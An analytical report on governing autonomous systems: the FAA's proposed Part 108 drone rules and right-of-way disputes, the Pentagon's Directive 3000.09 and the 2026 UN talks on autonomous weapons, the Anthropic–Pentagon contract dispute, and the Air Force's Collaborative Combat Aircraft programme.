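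The proposal sets no fixed maximum number of drones per coordinator. Autonomy Global (2025) summarises the limit as the number that one person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, and the FAA would judge each company's plan separately. Separate limits are better than one number for every kind of drone, since a survey drone over empty farmland needs less attention than a delivery drone over a suburb. But each limit depends heavily on whether the company plans for one faulty drone or for a storm that affects all its drones at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars.

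Companies would also use traffic services, which the FAA calls automated data service providers, to keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. The law firm Pillsbury says the FAA would certify these services under separate rules, Part 146. A company could also provide its own service under the same approval, according to NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025).

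### A delivery, a helicopter and a lost link

Suppose a company with a Part 108 permit sends a drone carrying medicine to a house five miles away. One coordinator is watching it along with several other drones. A medical helicopter approaches, broadcasting its position. A minute later, the drone loses its link.

| Moment | Who must act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service opens | The company | Gets FAA approval for the area, ensures that the data link covers it, and prepares a lost-link procedure |
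| Before the flight | The supervisor and the company | The supervisor ensures that staff are trained and the drone's operating limits are met; the company checks flight restrictions and hazards |
| On the way | The machine | Follows the route, while the traffic service helps keep it clear of other drones |
| The helicopter approaches | The machine | Detects the broadcast and gives way |
| The machine reacts badly or too late | The coordinator | Orders it to turn, hold or land |
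| The link fails | The machine | Follows its procedure, for example by flying home or landing at a prepared site |
| The link stays down | The coordinator | Follows the company's emergency procedure, which may include warning air traffic control |
| Afterwards | The company | Records who was assigned to the flight and reports the lost link to the FAA |

The supervisor might never hear about this flight while it is in the air. But if links kept failing in the same neighbourhood, the supervisor would be responsible for finding out why, and probably for stopping flights there.

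The danger is greatest when the link fails while the helicopter is still close. The coordinator can see the conflict on the screen but cannot send a command, so the drone must keep avoiding the helicopter on its own. It can do this if it receives the helicopter's broadcast directly, but if its warnings come from a traffic service on the ground, it may lose them along with the link. A company's plan for a lost link should therefore assume that the traffic service is lost too.

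If the other aircraft were a crop sprayer over farmland instead of a helicopter, and it wasn't broadcasting its position, the proposal would not require the drone to be able to detect it. The drone would have nothing to react to and the coordinator would not see the aircraft on the screen, so avoiding a collision would be up to the crop sprayer's pilot.

Fixed obstacles don't broadcast their position either. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona. The second repeated the first one's mistake, as the Waymos did at the closed section of Route 101. The company has to keep its map of hazards up to date, because a coordinator watching many drones may have very little time to save a second drone after the first has crashed.

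### From the pilot to the company

The FAA explained dropping the pilot's certificate by arguing that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It added that the industry depends on technology partly because a drone has no responsible person on board to keep it safe, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). That is a good reason to set high standards for the technology, but a weaker one to stop testing the people on the ground, who have to notice when the technology fails.

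Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* calls the change a shift from "Individual Certification to Organizational Accountability". The company would have to ensure that its staff are competent. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, even a supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would vouch for them instead of the FAA.

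There is a strong case for holding the company responsible, because it chooses the software and decides how much each person has to watch, as Uber did in Tempe. The FAA can also change far more by restricting a company's permit than by suspending one employee's licence.

But the FAA could hold companies responsible and still license individuals, as it does with airlines. A certificate gives staff some independence, because an employer cannot award it and a pilot who refuses an unsafe flight can take it to another job. It also lets the FAA keep an incompetent pilot from flying for anyone. Under the proposal, if a company dismissed a coordinator for ignoring alerts, a competitor could hire the same person. The Transportation Security Administration would check coordinators' backgrounds, in some cases with fingerprints, but only to identify security threats, not to assess competence.

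Today's certificate requires only a written test, so the loss is limited. But keeping some independent test for coordinators would cost the companies little, and California requires a driving licence even from people who only advise driverless cars.

Permits are the weakest part of the arrangement. If the FAA relies on companies to supervise themselves, it needs to know how well they do so. Yet a permit holder with 100 delivery drones would get a lighter review than a certificate holder and would not need the same safety management system. Uber's test division had no safety department, so a regulator cannot assume that a company will create one unless required to.

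### Who gives way

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed the right of way. At present a drone gives way to every crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this by default. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions, in which the drone must still give way:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position.
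- The encounter happens in the controlled airspace around busy airports, known as Class B and Class C.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter happens over the most densely populated areas.

Aircraft usually broadcast their position by radio about once a second, using a device called ADS-B. The FAA has required ADS-B in the busiest airspace since 2020, but many small aircraft elsewhere fly without it, including some crop sprayers, gliders and balloons.

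The proposal matches a drone's duties to its equipment. Near busy airports and over dense cities, drones would have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Elsewhere they would not have to, and a drone might carry only an ADS-B receiver, which cannot detect these aircraft, so the drone could not give way to them.

The trouble is that the other pilot probably cannot detect the drone either. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of the way. Suppose a crop sprayer at 140 mph meets a drone at 60 mph, head-on:

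- They close at 200 mph, or 293 feet per second.
- In 12.5 seconds they cover 293 × 12.5 = about 3,670 feet, so the pilot must spot the drone from seven-tenths of a mile away.
- From there, a drone three feet across looks little more than half as tall as the letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart.

A rule can make the pilot responsible for avoiding the drone, but the pilot may still not see that speck against the ground while flying low and watching for power lines.

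Pilots' groups objected to the proposed rule. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop sprayers, said many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft" (*FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations*, 2025). In *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, AOPA warned private pilots that those not broadcasting their position would keep their priority only in particular places. Helicopter operators also fly low, often away from airports, and their association wants the final rule to preserve "an equivalent level of safety" for everyone already using that airspace (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). Other commenters thought pilots would struggle to remember which rule applied where.

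Drone companies mostly supported the proposal. Their trade association, AUVSI, called it "a critical step", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Draft Part 108 BVLOS Rule Released*. They were more divided over how drones should detect other aircraft. One manufacturer told Aerospace America that an ADS-B receiver is light, but that adding a camera or radar would require a major redesign that might cost too much. At meetings with the FAA in January 2026, some in the industry supported requiring detection sensors. Others doubted that ADS-B works well at low altitude, or asked the FAA to set a performance standard and let companies choose the technology.

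Many commenters preferred a third solution, which was to require every low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast its position. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots. Portable devices could be much cheaper. A smaller group opposed any new requirement for crewed aircraft and thought drone companies should bear more of the cost.

That group has a fair point about who should pay, since the crop sprayers were there first and the drone companies would profit from the change. But that does not mean every drone needs radar. If portable devices work, helping to pay for them would probably cost drone companies less. Britain has used public money for this, refunding pilots half the price of a device, up to £250.

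Broadcasting would not solve everything, because a device can run out of battery without its owner noticing. The drone would then act as if the aircraft were not there. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comments on 28 January, it asked whether devices should warn the pilot when they stop working. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) reported that the agency had earlier refused to extend the comment period because of the White House's deadline. Nearly all of the new questions concerned portable devices, which suggests that the FAA was looking for ways to make more crewed aircraft visible.

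In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the FAA likewise plans to stop relying on pilots "looking out of plexiglass windows" and to build an airspace in which all aircraft detect one another electronically. That may eventually be safer for everyone, because people are poor at spotting small objects in the sky. But a right-of-way rule that depends on such a system should not take effect years before the system exists.

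### The GAO's findings

The GAO examined the same problem in *Transforming Aviation* (February 2026). Companies that fly drones beyond the operator's sight already have to show the FAA how the drones will detect and avoid other aircraft, using sensors, radar or ADS-B. The GAO was more concerned about communication. Two pilots on a collision course can often talk by radio, but the helicopter pilot in the example has no dependable way to contact the drone or its coordinator.

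The GAO found that the FAA had proposed rules on detection but "has not identified further actions" towards two-way communication. Its one recommendation was that the FAA decide who must do what, and by when, so that drones can both avoid other aircraft and communicate with them. The Department of Transportation agreed. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* cited the report as evidence that safety systems were not keeping pace with the number of drones.

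Two-way communication would help most when the software on one side has failed or the coordinator knows something the pilot does not. It would do little in the case of the crop sprayer, where neither side knows the other is there, so detection should come first.

### The rule in December 2026

On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major federal rules before publication. The rule was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The text under review is not public, and the FAA may have changed the right of way, the detection requirements or the coordinator's qualifications since its proposal.

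After Part 108 is published, it would still take time for drones to begin flying in large numbers. The rule relies on technical standards that industry groups write and the FAA accepts, and manufacturers then have to show that their drones meet them. Companies also need permits or certificates, and the FAA is only now creating a specialised workforce of drone inspectors. Industry officials told Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November that the rule would be a starting point for commercial growth.

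## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Under the FAA's proposed drone rule, the company that sends out a drone is responsible for the flight. For armed drones and other weapons, the US military has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which deals mainly with how much of an attack a machine may decide. The Department of Defense issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), when few governments had such a policy, and later replaced it with a version of the same name, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

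The directive sets out how the military must design, test and use weapons with autonomous functions, and which of them need permission from senior officials. It doesn't ban any type of weapon. Even a weapon that seeks out and attacks people without anyone approving the targets is allowed if those officials permit it and its use complies with the law of war. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

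### Three categories of weapon

A weapon's category depends on who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

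The Phalanx gun is operator-supervised in its automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, rank the ones a person has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. A missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when its seeker switches on.

The 2012 version did not define "specific target group". The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or type, such as one model of tank. The definition therefore excludes targets as broad as "any armored vehicle", though Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggested only that the wording might exclude them. The definition does not specify how far a group can spread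 out before it stops being a group.

A weapon can change category when the orders for using it change. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. If a commander dropped that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon without any new hardware. The directive forbids commanders to do this without the approval that an autonomous weapon needs.

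### Human judgement and testing

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment without approving each target, as in Horowitz's example of the missile.

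The directive also sets more specific requirements. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off. Bainbridge would probably have approved of these requirements, but good controls don't help much when an operator has only two seconds to use them.

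Testers must try weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work. The 2023 version also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, and tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram weapons that use AI. But it sets no maximum error rate. The military must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and officials decide what is acceptable.

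Some evidence suggests that projects do not always plan for this monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and includes some early-stage projects and tools that are not weapons. Still, the directive permits so much that it relies on this kind of monitoring.

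### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. They check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the weapon has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check the test results, the training and a full legal review. If the military later makes substantial changes to the software, the targets or the places of use, the weapon needs both approvals again.

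Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attack. They may select only objects as targets, such as incoming missiles.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again by engaging only objects.
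4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | Not defined | A discrete group, not a class or type |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed sites and vehicles | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles |
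| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | Must not attack targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

The last two changes loosen the directive less than they seem to. A drone that chose new targets after losing its link would be acting as an autonomous weapon, and the military would need senior approval to use it that way. Another paragraph of the 2023 version still requires a legal review of every weapon of this kind. Even so, the old lost-link rule was worth keeping because it gave engineers and testers a precise requirement to build and test against.

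### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case that tests these definitions. A reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a commander approves an attack by a group of drones. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones pursue individual tanks?

The attack is clearly semi-autonomous when the commander approves it, because a particular tank formation is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. But a lot can change in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. If the tanks scatter at once and drive at 15 mph, each could be 5 miles away by then, and the drones would have to search a circle of about 79 square miles (π × 5²). That area may contain other units' tanks, tanks whose crews are surrendering, and tanks parked beside houses.

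The answer depends on what connects each tank to the formation that the commander selected.

| What happens after the tanks scatter | Category | Who selected the tank |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft tracks each tank from the formation to its hiding place and passes the positions to the drones | Semi-autonomous | The commander |
| The drones send back pictures, and an operator picks out single tanks | Semi-autonomous | The operator |
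| The drones attack any tank of the right model in the area | Autonomous | The drones, within limits that people set |
| The drones cannot match any tank to the formation and break off | Semi-autonomous | Nobody |

Just Security says it is uncertain whether the drones may search for single tanks. The directive is clearer about drones that search for a particular model of tank, because a model is not a specific target group. These drones may do so only if senior officials have approved them as autonomous weapons or the deputy secretary has waived the review. Otherwise they must ask an operator or stop, and if the enemy is jamming the link to the operator, they must stop.

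The hard case is a partial match, and the directive does not specify whether one is enough. For example, a drone might find a tank of the right model at the end of fresh tracks leading from the formation's last position, and estimate an 80% chance that it is one of the selected tanks.

Several people's decisions would have contributed to an attack on that tank. The commander launched the drones knowing that tanks move, engineers decided how close a match the drones need before attacking, and officials approved the weapon or decided it did not need their approval. The commander should at least know before launch what the drones will do if the formation has left.

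### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, because an autonomous machine will do things they could not predict, and they may have warned the military about this.
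3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, because the machine chooses its own targets and the commander does not control that choice.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using such a weapon is unethical.

Sparrow had in mind a fairly advanced machine that learns from experience and acts for its own reasons. His main example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but are too young to bear full responsibility.

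The drones in the tank example are much simpler. Suppose one of them mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a tank and kills the farmer. If the commander knew that people were farming there and let the drones hunt by model anyway, there is no gap in responsibility, because the commander took an obvious risk with the farmer's life. If the engineers hid poor test results, they are to blame.

A responsibility gap arises only if everyone was careful, so that the tests were thorough, the area seemed empty, and the software failed in a way nobody had seen. But an ordinary artillery shell can also malfunction and kill a farmer without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude that all artillery is unethical. Sparrow could reply that a shell does not choose its target. This reply is weak for a drone that matches shapes, but it gets stronger as software becomes more capable and harder to predict.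 His argument is therefore a good reason to reject weapons that nobody can predict, but a much weaker reason to reject every weapon that the directive calls autonomous.

### The reply from command responsibility

Horowitz gives the usual reply, that commanders are responsible for any weapon they choose to use. In international law, though, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning, under which commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This does not fit a drone well, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

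A commander's direct duties are a better basis for the reply. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Those who plan an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Whatever the drones then do, a commander who releases them near a village without knowing what they will attack personally breaks these duties.

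In the tank example, this reply works well if the commander knew how the drones behave when a formation scatters, but it fails if the commander was told that they would attack only the formation when the manufacturer had set them to attack any tank nearby. Just Security says it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for unlawful attacks after the tanks had scattered. The reply therefore depends on training and honest test results, which give the commander the knowledge that responsibility requires.

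The directive offers little to victims. An honest mistake in war is usually not a crime, so the accountable commander may face no penalty if an autonomous weapon kills a farmer by mistake. Under Britain's law on automated vehicles, a cyclist injured by a self-driving car can claim from an insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. The farmer's family would generally have no such right, although armed forces sometimes choose to pay compensation.

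### Meaningful human control

Campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without saying exactly what would count. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

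If the commander wanted to stop the tanks from reaching a bridge, a drone that attacks an abandoned tank 5 miles away is not tracking that reason, because the tank no longer threatens the bridge. The drone would be tracking the commander's reason if it broke off when it could not find the formation, even with its link jammed. Tracing requires that the commander or someone else in the chain understood beforehand how the drones would behave if the tanks scattered.

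Control in this sense doesn't require anyone to be watching, and it may be missing even when someone is watching. For example, an operator who approves ten blurred pictures in ten seconds is in the loop but may not understand what they are approving.

This is more useful than asking only whether a person pressed a button, but it is hard to turn into a test. Engineers can measure how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they cannot directly measure whether it responds to a commander's reasons, and the two conditions do not specify how reliably it must do so. The best approach is probably to translate the reasons into specific behaviour, such as breaking off when the formation scatters, and test for that. The directive's limits on time and area already do this in part.

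### The Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That statement goes further than the directive, which lets officials approve weapons that operate with no human in the loop.

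The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plans. According to the same report, the military revised a targeting manual in April without announcing the change. The manual envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing any.

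Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considers the need for meaningful human control urgent. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it called for negotiations on a binding law, citing growing reports that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people probably would not stop drones from targeting tanks, which are military objects. But a drone that might mistake a tractor for a tank could fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons.

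The ICRC's position sets the most sensible limits of the three. Software can often recognise a warship or a tank by its shape, but whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender depends on behaviour and context. The Pentagon asks the public to trust internal reviews under a policy that the department can change.

### The UN talks after the 2026 meetings

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

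On 5 September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. It no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons, and it leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

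According to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which relayed a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, the deletions also included a provision for people to review AI-chosen targets before an attack. The US and Russian teams each brought about ten legal experts to the last 15 hours of talks, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the two teams' edits.

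The US position looks odd at first because "traceable" and "reliable" are two of the principles that the Pentagon's own directive applies to AI in weapons. One likely explanation is that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy but not a treaty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch similarly argues that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to keep a military or technological lead.

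The convention's members then met in Geneva for five days in November. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Early on 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years developing an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

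The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

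The ICRC has the better case, since the members could have begun negotiations and left the hardest questions for later. If the consensus rule blocks a treaty again in 2028, willing countries could write one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties, so a treaty made this way would probably set clearer rules but fail to bind some of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

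### The overdue revision, Anthropic and Congress

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but Segye Ilbo reported in late September that the new version was not yet public, and there was still no public sign of it in early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting manual. Either way, the 2023 version is the latest one the public can read.

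Nguyen and Horowitz, both former national security officials, assessed the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz thought an update made sense because the technology is changing so fast, and welcomed the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' accountability. But its accountability clause is mostly about privacy, free speech and civil liberties, and does not settle who would answer for the farmer in the tank example.

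The memorandum also responds to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and designated the company a supply-chain risk. By the start of October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the defence news site C4ISRNET.

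Because neither US law nor the directive bans autonomous weapons, "all lawful purposes" could include them, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than government policy. The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could restrict a system soldiers depend on, and the memorandum requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling such systems without the government's approval. But that concern is about who controls a system already in use, and a company can accept it and still decline to sell its model for a particular purpose. Nguyen thinks Congress should write limits on the military's use of AI into law, so that they do not depend on the executive branch alone.

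A proposed provision in the 2027 defence bill would put a rule on human responsibility into statute, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite as it can a directive. The bill had not become law by early December.

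## Uncrewed fighters that fly with piloted aircraft

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones that will fly and fight beside its piloted fighters. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs. Each drone flies itself, and a pilot in a nearby fighter tells it what to do. Under the Pentagon's directive, a CCA is a semi-autonomous weapon as long as an operator selects its targets.

Two companies are building the first CCAs. General Atomics, which made the Predator and Reaper, developed the YFQ-42A Vengeance. Anduril developed the YFQ-44A Fury. The "Y" marks a prototype, so the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. Both prototypes first flew in 2025.

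### Why the Air Force wants them

The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because fighters are expensive, while China has built long-range missiles and dense air defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) explains that the service hopes to overwhelm those defences with more aircraft than it could afford if all were crewed fighters. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the service's chief of staff, argued in 2023 that an enemy facing many aircraft has to decide which ones are worth a missile.

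A commander can also send a drone where the risk to a pilot would be too high. The Air Force calls CCAs "attritable", meaning affordable enough to risk in combat, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. Range also matters, because distances in the Pacific are long. A drone carrying sensors and missiles ahead of a fighter lets the pilot stay further back.

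The Air Force wants about 1,000 CCAs. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called this number a "planning assumption", according to the Congressional Research Service. It is based on two drones for each of 500 advanced fighters, not on an estimate of how many drones would win a particular war. The service plans to have more than 150 by the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032.

The drones are meant to add to the crewed fleet. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) reports that the Air Force had 1,098 crewed fighters in May 2026, below the legal minimum of 1,145, and that its 2025 plan set a goal of 1,558 by 2035. Adding 1,000 CCAs to those 1,558 fighters would make about two-fifths of the combined fleet uncrewed. That is more than the one-third Congress wanted for deep-strike aircraft by 2010, but the drones would not replace any pilots.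 Bills in both chambers would keep CCAs out of the fighter count, so the Air Force could not meet its legal minimum by buying drones instead.

### What a CCA costs

The Air Force wants each CCA to cost at most a third as much as an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million. At that price, it could buy three F-35s and six CCAs for the price of five F-35s. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase, said the service is meeting or beating its goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. But the actual price is classified, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

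One outside estimate is fairly close. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, cites the trade publisher Shephard Media, which estimated that the first 150 aircraft would cost about $4.5 billion to buy, or $30 million each. Including development, the estimate is $8.9 billion, or about $59 million each. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with the F-35's purchase price, which also excludes development. To bring down the higher figure, the Air Force needs the larger fleet, which would spread the development cost over more aircraft.

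A $30 million aircraft is still expensive to lose. The Army's doubts about its Robotic Combat Vehicle apply here too. A CCA is harder to hit than a ground robot, but it is vulnerable on the runway. The Air Force also has to store and guard hundreds of them.

The service expects to save money on training, because pilots could practise with simulated CCAs while the real ones stay on the ground. That would reduce maintenance, but it would also leave pilots with less experience of how the real aircraft behave.

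### Flight software and mission software

A CCA's flight software keeps it in the air by moving the control surfaces, holding the aircraft steady and preventing it from stalling. The mission software determines how to carry out a task. If the pilot orders a search of an area, it selects the route, height and speed, points the sensors, and passes its choices to the flight software. In Michon's terms, the flight software handles the operational effort and the mission software handles most of the tactical effort.

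The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. In June 2026 it gave both aircraft makers production contracts and selected six companies that may supply the software. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received money for a first six-month round of competition. After a second round, the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

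This arrangement depends on a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to any of the aircraft. Without one, the company that built an aircraft could become the only one able to upgrade it. In a convincing demonstration of the standard in February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew a set of test manoeuvres with Shield AI's Hivemind software, then switched in mid-air to Anduril's Lattice and repeated them (DroneXL, 2026).

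The Air Force will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software provides useful combat capability, which it will judge partly from operators' feedback. This gives suppliers a good incentive, because pilots can object to software that prompts them too often or behaves unpredictably.

Buying the mission software separately from the aircraft makes testing easier in one respect, because engineers who change only the software should not have to prove again that the aircraft is stable. It also makes testing harder, because two aircraft and six software suppliers make 12 possible combinations, and a program that works well in one aircraft may exceed the other's limits. Choosing one main supplier would reduce the 12 combinations to two.

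Shield AI expects the Air Force to eventually fly a mission, update the drones' software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Overnight updates would be valuable against an enemy who keeps changing tactics, but a pilot could then take off beside a drone that behaves differently from the day before. One night also leaves little time for the safety checks that the directive requires.

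### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for this aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Test flights resumed about six weeks later with a software fix, and Helfrich said the crash did not affect the Air Force's choice of manufacturers.

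The fault was in the flight software, so it was clear which company had to fix it. It would be much less clear if the flight software and the mission software failed together. For example, the mission software might order a sharp turn that is safe with an empty weapons bay but not with a full one, and the aircraft might crash. The mission software's supplier could point out that the turn was within the published limits, and the manufacturer could answer that those limits assumed a lighter load.

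In that case, the Air Force would be responsible for the combination, because it owns the standard that connects the two and decided to fly them together. It has taken on work that a single contractor would otherwise do. Competition may well be worth the extra work, but only if the service has enough engineers of its own to find such conflicts before a flight.

### DARPA's dogfights

Much of the public evidence that software can handle air combat comes from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In August 2020, eight teams entered software in the programme's contest of simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. The winning software, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual reality headset.

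The simulation favoured the software by giving it the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can provide. The software also used head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because they risk a collision. The result showed that software could manoeuvre and aim extremely well with perfect information. Shield AI bought Heron the following year and is now competing to supply the CCA's mission software.

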